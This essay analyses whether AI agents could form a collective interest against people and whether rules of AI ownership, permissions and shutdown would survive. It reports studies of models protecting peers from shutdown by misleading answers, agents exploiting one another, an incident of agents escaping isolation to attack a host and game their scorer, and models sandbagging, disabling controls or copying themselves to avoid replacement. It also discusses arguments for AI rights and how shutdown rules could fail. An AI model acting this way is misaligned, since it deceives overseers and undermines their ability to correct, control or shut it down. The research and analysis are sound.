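*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether AI models protect each other. Eight models were given tasks that would lead to another AI system being shut down, such as grading its poor work. All eight sometimes protected the other system without being told to, for instance by giving misleading answers or interfering with the shutdown, and in some conditions the rate reached 99 per cent. They protected even systems that had been uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming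 other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity".

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), favours the more general explanation. It mostly confirmed the direction of the original results in five models. The replicators also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI system, where a low score would get the employee fired. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI system. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to grade honestly, but it counts against the view that models are loyal to AI systems as such and would side with them as a political group.

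### Trade and exploitation among agents

Agents can develop conflicting interests when they have to share something scarce. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created 24 small worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent had a stock of energy that fell every day and with every call to the model, and the agent dropped out when its energy reached zero. Agents could earn more energy by solving one of three tasks offered each day. In an earlier world with no work to do, agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything.

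In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents transferred energy 86 times. Thirty-four of these transfers went to agents that would otherwise have lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients kept going. Agents also made loans and traded votes for work. One candidate promised another agent a job in return for its support, won the election, gave the jobs to others and later admitted breaking the promise. Access to work and energy became more unequal when the elected leader could assign tasks than when the computer assigned them at random.

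These interests came from the rules of the world. When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive in four further worlds, agents helped one another about as much as before. In another four, where running out of energy had no consequences, agents made only one transfer, against 41 in comparable worlds, though they still competed for tasks. This suggests that an operator may be able to create or remove some common interests by changing what agents need to keep working. The worlds contained no people, so the experiment can't show whether agents would unite against people.

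*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studied coalitions more directly, in ten simulations that each used 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. An agent on its own lost 1 per round. Agents in a group split that loss equally, but each follower also lost 0.6 by giving up control to a leader. Followers were therefore better off in a group of three or more than alone, if the leader was honest. The leader could take 0.4 a round from any follower, who would leave after five rounds.

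Taking from a follower brings the leader about 2 over the five rounds. In a group of seven, losing the follower for good raises the leader's share of the cost from 1/7 to 1/6, which adds up to about 2.3 over the rest of the game, so the leader does better by staying honest. In a group of eight, the loss is about 1.7, so the leader does better by taking the money. Larger groups save more, but their leaders are harder to keep honest.

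The copies formed groups in every simulation, and some groups grew to 14 members. They also exploited each other heavily despite sharing the same weights, although the game rewarded them for doing so. In the simulations that began with one leader over everyone, leaders took more than the whole gain from cooperation, leaving followers slightly worse off than if they had worked alone. When agents began independently, leaders took 92 per cent of the gain. Leaders could keep taking this much partly because new followers often replaced those who left.

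Simulations like these can show what models are able to do, and comparing two versions of a scenario can show what changes their behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of what agents would do in ordinary use, because researchers choose the payoffs and control nearly everything the agents know about each other, and a model may treat the scenario as a test or a story. The results can also be fragile. In the peer-protection experiments, more reasoning made one model more protective and two others less so. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, the results differed from those they had published.

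### The agents that organised in July 2026

One case happened outside a simulation, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines their messages and records of their reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model.

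These agents clearly passed the tests of awareness and communication. They called each other peers and themselves a collective, divided the work and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. A signature proved that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was trustworthy.

More surprisingly, Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because recruiters sought out agents that had almost used up their computing budgets, and some volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. The investigators also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, and they warn that it may have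 exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The agents' common interest was narrow. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their aim was to fool the system that scored them. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 were looking for information about the scoring, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues describe no demands for rights or better treatment, and no attempt to change the rules for AI agents in general.

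Many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running on 12 July, and activity dropped sharply. But a different set of agents later found the messages and copied the practice of signing them. A group whose members last only days may therefore be able to pass on its methods by leaving written records that its successors can read. Relying on agents to report each other also seems risky, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

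### Acting alike without organising

Copies of an AI agent may be able to act together without communicating. Suppose each of the twenty households on the road full of potholes can contribute 100 to repairs, and each contribution is worth 15 to every household. A household that pays is 85 worse off than if it had stayed out, whatever the others do, yet each household would gain 200 if all twenty paid. If the households were instead twenty copies of an agent in identical situations, and all responded in the same way, either all would pay or none would, so none could free-ride.

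An agent that understood this might compare 200 with nothing and decide to contribute. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others'. But the copies don't have to reason this way, because if training has inclined one of them to contribute, it has inclined the rest to do the same.

A mass refusal to work can be more likely when copies of an agent respond alike. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and can cope unless at least 600 refuse an instruction. Each copy has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about 300 refuse, and the chance of reaching 600 is practically zero. If they always respond alike, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 1,000 refuse. This requires no coordination, so the company could read every message between the agents and find no sign of a plan.

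Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they receive different instructions and their answers vary partly by chance. Correlation can also help the operator, because a change that gets one copy to comply may get them all to comply. Agents that merely respond alike can stop work together, but they would need to communicate to negotiate a settlement or change their plan when the other side makes an offer.

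There is little direct evidence on how often agents make the same decisions in political situations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced. The two models agreed on whether to volunteer as leader 96 per cent of the time, but both nearly always volunteered, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. They agreed on whether to exploit followers 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance. The researchers did not test whether copies of one model made the same choices. Laurito and colleagues provide better evidence of parallel behaviour, because models from four companies tended to prefer the same kind of text without any contact with each other.

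Olson's theory depends on how many members a group has, and it is unclear how to count AI agents. A million copies are a very large group if each decides for itself, but if they all decide alike, the relevant number may be closer to the handful of models they run on.

### Owners and everyone else

Research on pricing shows that agents can cooperate for the benefit of the firms they set prices for, rather than their own. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both returned to high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that agents based on language models could also settle on high prices,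 and that small changes in their instructions affected how high. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.

This kind of collusion includes a way to punish members that stop cooperating, which many political groups lack. But the sellers keep the extra profit, and their customers pay for it. The agents act together only because high prices benefit both owners.

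That points to a class division between people who own AI and people who don't. Elster defined a class as people whose possessions lead them to do the same things to make the best use of them. Agents have no possessions, whereas the companies that own the leading models and data centres have a great deal to protect. These companies are also few, so by Olson's reasoning each may gain enough from a favourable law to lobby for it alone. Their interests still differ in places. For example, a company with the strongest model may welcome an expensive licensing system that keeps out its competitors.

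The division could also be between people who can afford AI and people who can't. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax". If companies use models to screen applications or choose suppliers, people may have to pay for AI writing help to avoid being turned down. They also consider a more speculative future in which autonomous agents do much of the trading. If those agents favored AI-written offers, people as a whole could be marginalized in the economy, even if the agents weren't trying to exclude them.

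We could tell these possibilities apart by watching agents whose principals are in conflict. If a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent each bargain for their own client, the division is still between the landlord and the tenant. If they agree on terms that give both agents more computing time but leave both clients worse off, they have begun to act as a group of their own. The July 2026 case can't settle this, because all the agents were working for OpenAI.

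## Whether rules written for weaker AI agents would survive

If a landlord's AI agent and a tenant's AI agent made a deal that served only themselves, they would break rules that people wrote while AI agents were weak. Four of these rules matter most here. An AI system is somebody's property. It can't own anything or make a contract in its own name. Its owner may alter it or shut it down. And it may do only what people have permitted, such as spending up to a set limit.

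### The legal position in 2026

Under American law, an AI system belongs to whoever creates it and has no rights or duties. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the owner may copy, change or delete the system at will, and that the law protects the owner against anyone who interferes.

AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties) or to declare that AI is not conscious. By September 2026, four states had passed such laws. Idaho was first, in 2022, when the debate was mostly about rights for animals and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, although Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) noted that AI had no desire to buy property or sue anyone.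 Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood.

A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The state's House approved it by 93 votes to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient. Cody Maynard, who filed a bill in Oklahoma, argues in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would".

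These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Corporations are legal persons, however, and according to AI Frontiers the laws do not address whether AI agents may run them.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) argues that every such law closes the question permanently. That seems too strong, since these are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. South Africa's property clause, by contrast, needs a two-thirds majority to change. The lopsided votes show broad support for the rules today, but the laws would offer little protection if that support disappeared.

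A rule can also lose its force without anyone repealing it:

| Rule | What enforces it now | How it could fail while still on the books |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are property | Courts and police back the owner | The owner can't afford to lose the agent's work |
| They can't own or contract | Banks and courts deal only with legal persons | Agents run a company whose directors sign whatever they propose |
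| Owners may alter them or shut them down | Owners control the machines | Copies run on machines the owner can't reach |
| They act under permissions | Passwords and spending limits | Permissions become so broad that nobody checks how agents use them |

### Why penalties depend on these rules

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by breaking a rule, with a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing 30. The expected penalty is 15, so the agent obeys. But if it could escape the penalty 40 per cent of the time when caught, perhaps because a copy was running elsewhere, the expected penalty would fall to 9 and the agent would break the rule. The government could raise the penalty, but no penalty would deter an agent that always escapes. An agent that could get the rule repealed by giving up 8 would do that instead, even if it could never escape punishment.

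Salib and Goldstein describe a different weakness. If an agent expects its owner to delete or retrain it anyway, the threat of more punishment won't deter it, because it has nothing further to lose. Fines don't work either, because it has no money. To deter an agent, people need to leave it something it wants to keep and remain able to take it away. The ban on owning property makes it harder to give the agent something to lose, and if the agent becomes more powerful, people may no longer be able to take away what it has.

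### Buying back lost power

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elite spending, landowners who lose control of politics buy enough extra influence to cancel the loss. If the model is applied to AI, AI agents or their owners could try to offset the rules, or people could try to offset their own loss of capability.

The companies that direct AI agents fit the landowners' role best. They are few, each has a lot at stake, and they can own property and lobby regardless of how the law treats their software. If a law required a person to approve every payment an agent made, these companies would have good reason to fight it. But they would probably defend the rule that AI systems are property, because it entitles them to what the agents earn. On this reasoning, limits on what agents may do would weaken long before the companies' ownership of them did.

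The model fits less well if agents have aims of their own. Landowners who lost an election still had their land, but an agent that can't own anything would have to use other people's money, persuade someone to act for it or threaten to stop work. A ban on ownership is more like Chile's secret ballot than like extending the vote, because it reduces how much power the other side can gain through its efforts. The model's assumption that members of a group won't leave the work to each other may hold better for agents than for landowners, since copies of an agent may all respond alike.

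People could also be in the position of the old elite, spending on inspections, guarded data centres and stricter laws to make up for being less capable than AI. Suppose ten governments and companies each spend 0.5 units a year on control, and each unit of spending buys 2 units of power. If the AI agents' power grows by 4 units every year, each of the ten has to raise its annual spending by 0.2 every year to keep the same chance of staying in control. After ten years, each is spending 2.5 units a year, five times as much as at the start.

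The landowners faced a single fixed loss, so they could adjust to it once. People facing AI might have to keep adjusting, and their spending might buy less each year if AI agents also did the inspecting and guarding. The money would come from property income, which depends on some of the rules they are trying to defend. In the model, an elite also stops spending once the other side is too strong for its money to make a difference. The model therefore gives some reason to expect people to offset a modest loss of capability, but not an unlimited one.

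### The city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that rules written for weaker AI agents would not survive. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are legally bound to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict when or how this arrangement would end, but that one can be fairly confident the humans would eventually hold the power.

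The supplement also argues that AI systems might not protect human property even if they need property law themselves. A single dominant AI would not need it. Several AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can collect eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. They might also have ways to build trust that people can't use, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly designing a successor to represent them. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

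The comparison assumes a very large gap in ability. Mice did not write the city's laws and can't tell when someone breaks them, whereas people start out controlling the machines that AI runs on. Anyone who doubts that the gap will become so wide has little reason to accept the conclusion. The comparison is more persuasive as a description of where things would end if the gap did become that wide.

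But even with a gap that wide, what happens to the mice, or to any weaker side, depends partly on what the stronger side cares about. Many places allow people to leave money in trust for a pet, and courts enforce the trust although the pet can't sue. The supplement mentions protections of this kind and rightly attributes them to human values and tastes.

### Landowners and industrialists

The European aristocracy is a less extreme comparison. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within a century or two they had become a minor force in most industrial countries. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and landowners could not tell in advance which ventures would succeed. Many industrialists started with one mill and paid for the next out of profits. Even where landowners invested, the people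 who ran a business understood it far better than its shareholders did.

People might lose their share of the economy to AI agents in the same gradual way, even if they owned everything at the start. If 1 per cent of their remaining share passed to AI agents in each round of investment, they would hold half after about 69 rounds. If 10 per cent passed each time, they would fall below half after seven. Fast growth would shorten the rounds. People could become much richer in the meantime, because a small share of a huge economy can be worth more than all of today's economy.

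Property law survived the British aristocracy's decline, however. Landowners mostly kept their estates but lost political privileges. Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and took away the House of Lords' veto over most bills in 1911. If AI follows this pattern, ownership rules might survive while people lose the ability to shape new ones.

The current ban on AI property should also prevent some of this leakage, since wealth that one investor fails to capture goes to other people or their companies. The ban does less to limit the advantage managers have over shareholders, because an agent that runs a company its owners don't understand can control a great deal of capital without owning any.

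### Property rules that AI agents also need

A weak group's rights are safest when stronger groups need the same rules, and the economist Robin Hanson recommends arranging this deliberately. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that people have learned to live peacefully with foreigners through trade, contracts and treaties, without needing to share their values. He wants AI systems to settle disputes among themselves through the same institutions they use with people. He also wants to mix the two groups, so that many alliances include both people and AI systems.

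In Hanson's approach, people in an AI economy are a little like pensioners who retire abroad. They no longer need jobs, but they do need the local courts to protect their savings. He accepts that people have something to fear from AI and that its values make some difference, but he objects to worrying so much about values that we neglect the means of keeping the peace.

Whether AI agents would protect human savings depends partly on how much they could gain by taking them, so a small human share of wealth may be safer than a large one. Suppose ten equally rich agents hold 95 per cent of all wealth and people hold the other 5. If the agents seized the human share and split it equally, each agent's share would rise from 9.5 to 10 per cent. The seizure would not be worth the risk if it made each agent more than 5 per cent likely to lose everything in a later seizure. If people held half of all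 wealth, each agent could double its share, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the seizure.

This protection works only if agents worry that their own property could be taken next. The line between people and AI is clear, so agents could agree to take from people without casting doubt on their own property. Hanson's advice to mix the groups addresses this problem. If people and agents owned shares in the same companies, it would be harder to rob one group without disrupting the other's business.

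Young workers could vote to confiscate pensioners' savings, but they expect to grow old themselves, many love their parents, and a campaign to do it would be hard to organise. AI agents won't turn into people and may be good at organising, so the only one of these restraints left would be the chance that they care about us.

People could also defend the rules through AI agents that are loyal to them, much as a client who knows no law relies on a lawyer. Human weakness would then matter less, because the contest would be between AI agents with different principals. But people would have to know which agents were loyal, and some of those agents would need to be about as capable as the hostile ones. This solution assumes that developers have made at least some powerful agents loyal.

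### Salib and Goldstein's game

Trade could protect people even from agents that are not loyal to them, provided both sides would lose too much by fighting. Salib and Goldstein model this argument as a game between people and AI systems. They assume the AI systems have goals people don't want, can anticipate what people will do and have some chance of winning a fight. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to disable it permanently. Shutting the AI systems down or retraining them counts as an attack by people.

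| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace would give the two sides the most in total. But each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does. If the other side keeps the peace, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each.

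People could try to prevent the fight by giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. AI systems would still have to work for people, but people could not treat them as badly. If AI systems then got 1,500 from obeying and people got 3,500, both would accept the arrangement, because AI systems could get only 1,000 by fighting and people could get only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

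This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because people would have to give AI systems at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving themselves 2,999 at most. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people give something up with every protection. If people expected AI to grow stronger, they would have the same reason to attack early that a declining state has.

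Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. An AI system might provide a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Neither side could enforce a promise not to destroy the other, because the loser would be unable to go to court, but courts can enforce ordinary sales. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

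This result leaves out discounting, which makes later gains worth less. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.999 of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, so attacking is still better. If each side values a gain next year at 0.95 of the same gain this year, endless trade must bring in at least 250 a year to match the 5,000 a side could win by force, or 5 per cent of that prize every year. That is possible in a fast-growing economy, but far from guaranteed.

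The model also assumes that a side that attacks ends up with the payoff in the table, whatever it has already earned. If an attacker could keep its earnings, only the prospect of future trade would restrain it, even after 1,667 exchanges. An AI system that expected to need people less each year might trade peacefully for a long time and then attack.

### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer, but they think comparative advantage could delay that for a long time. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but an accountant charges $300. She hires the accountant, even though she would finish sooner, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers, if doing the work itself used up scarce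 computing power.

However, the payment has to be enough for people to live on. If AI systems lacked energy most, feeding and housing people would use energy the systems wanted for themselves. Hanson's article mentions that when cars arrived, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their keep, even though they could still pull carts. Comparative advantage can explain why some trade with the weaker side remains profitable, but not why the weaker side would earn enough to survive.

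### Whether rights would speed the shift

The main objection to the proposal is that an AI system with a bank account could buy computing power, political influence or weapons. AI Frontiers raises this risk and adds that a company could create a vast number of copies, each with its own rights. English merchants similarly became dangerous to the king by keeping the profits of trade.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make a difference only for AI systems of moderate power, because people can control weaker systems anyway and much stronger ones have no need to trade. For systems in between, they think a fight is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They concede that the delay would be harmful if an AI system used the time to become unbeatable. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons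 and political influence. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce or comprehensive privacy rights.

This reply depends heavily on the claim that a fight would otherwise be almost certain. If people could control such systems for another ten years, or stop building them, they would give up an advantage for little in return by granting them property. The proposed duties also have the weakness they are meant to fix. A ban on buying influence is another rule written for a weaker party, and it works only while someone can enforce it.

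Salib and Goldstein favour granting AI systems rights early, to show that people are serious about cooperating. They reassure critics that people could still withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. But an AI system that knows this has less reason to trust the rights. Making them harder to withdraw would make them more credible, but also more dangerous if granting them proved to be a mistake.

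A related argument for legal freedom is that it could make AI systems more honest. An AI system that expects people to delete it for having the wrong goals has a reason to hide them. If it could pursue those goals openly, it might not need to lie. For example, a legally free AI system of roughly human ability that wanted as many paperclips as possible could earn money and buy them, rather than steal them and risk losing everything. People would also lose little by freeing an AI that turned out to share their goals, because it could give them what it earned.

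But the same system would get even more paperclips by earning money and also cheating whenever it expected to get away with it. Whatever the law forbids, some agents will gain by doing it. An agent that profited from a pandemic, and could not fall ill itself, might start one despite a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Most of the people we live among don't want to start a pandemic, so it seems natural to us that an agent would resent a ban on owning property but accept a ban on making viruses. Defenders of legal freedom reply that people with very different goals mostly live in peace because they seldom gain from crime. This is plausible for agents about as strong as the police, but much less so for stronger ones.

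### Applying the historical conditions

Slow change gives both sides more time to adapt. The landowners' decline took generations, and some of them moved their money into industry. Tennessee took fourteen months, from February 2025 to April 2026, to pass a short bill about the meaning of a word. If agents became much stronger in that time, legislators would be revising rules for systems that no longer existed. A fast shift would also give people a reason to shut agents down early, and agents a reason to hide how strong they were. Lasting trade and gradually better laws both look less likely if AI progress is rapid.

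Like a runaway serf, an AI agent that copied itself to another company's computers would depend on whether its new host reported it or put it to work. Shutdown rules are therefore only as strong as the cooperation among the companies and countries that could run a stolen copy. A government might be eager to host one if it expected a military advantage. On this condition, the case that the rules would fail seems stronger, unless governments agree to return or delete runaway systems and can check that others do the same.

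Agents that faithfully serve rival clients would find it hard to unite against human property law, and people could look for allies among them. Salib and Goldstein's game leaves this out because it treats all AI systems as one player. But people are divided too, which could help the agents, since competing companies and states may each loosen their controls. The agents that organised at OpenAI in July 2026 did so within days, while governments usually take years to reach agreements.

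People now control power stations, chip factories and physical access to data centres, which gives them the kind of power Chile's officers had through their army. Salib and Goldstein suggest also preparing a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI attacked, which would hurt AI much more than people. Such assets protect people only while agents can't take them over or build their own. Even then, the other side may decide that seizing an asset is worth the damage, as Zimbabwe's farmers found.

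Together, these conditions make it more likely that the four rules would hold for a while, particularly if agents gain power slowly, have few places to move to and remain divided, but none of the conditions clearly favours the survival of all four over a long period. They also suggest that the rules would fail at different times. For example, a ban on AI property could outlast the practical ability to switch agents off, as long as agents could get what they wanted through companies that people nominally owned.

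### Agents that value the rules

Finally, the rules may survive if the stronger side has come to value them for their own sake. An AI agent that cared about human law the way many military officers care about civilian rule would obey it even when it could safely break it. The other protections all depend on agents needing people, fearing them or being unable to unite, and each could disappear as agents become more capable.

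Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI agents to want to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein would also use outside pressure, for instance by letting people sue AI systems and collect money from them. The two approaches are compatible, but outside pressure stops working once an agent is strong enough to ignore it.

Agents' desire to obey the law may still not be enough to protect people, because law-abiding agents could try to change the law by legal means. If agents gained the vote or controlled the people who had it, they could raise taxes on land and energy until most people could no longer afford either, without committing a crime. To protect people, agents would also have to value what the rules are for, or at least people's right to decide what the rules should be. Hanson's contrast between shared law and shared values would then largely disappear.

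This limits how far incentives can replace alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Incentives are attractive because they don't require anyone to know or control what an agent wants. They could restrain dangerous agents that still have something to gain from people, which might give developers more time. But an agent that no longer needs or fears people will keep the rules only if it wants to. If developers learn to make agents that reliably value the law, they can probably also make agents that don't want to own property or resist shutdown, which would remove much of the reason for giving agents rights.

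It is hard to tell in advance whether an agent values the rules, because a weak agent has good reason to obey them either way. Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which researchers told older models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models deliberately made mistakes in their work, tried to disable the controls on them, or tried to copy themselves to another computer. A model that did none of these things might have accepted its replacement or judged that resistance would fail.
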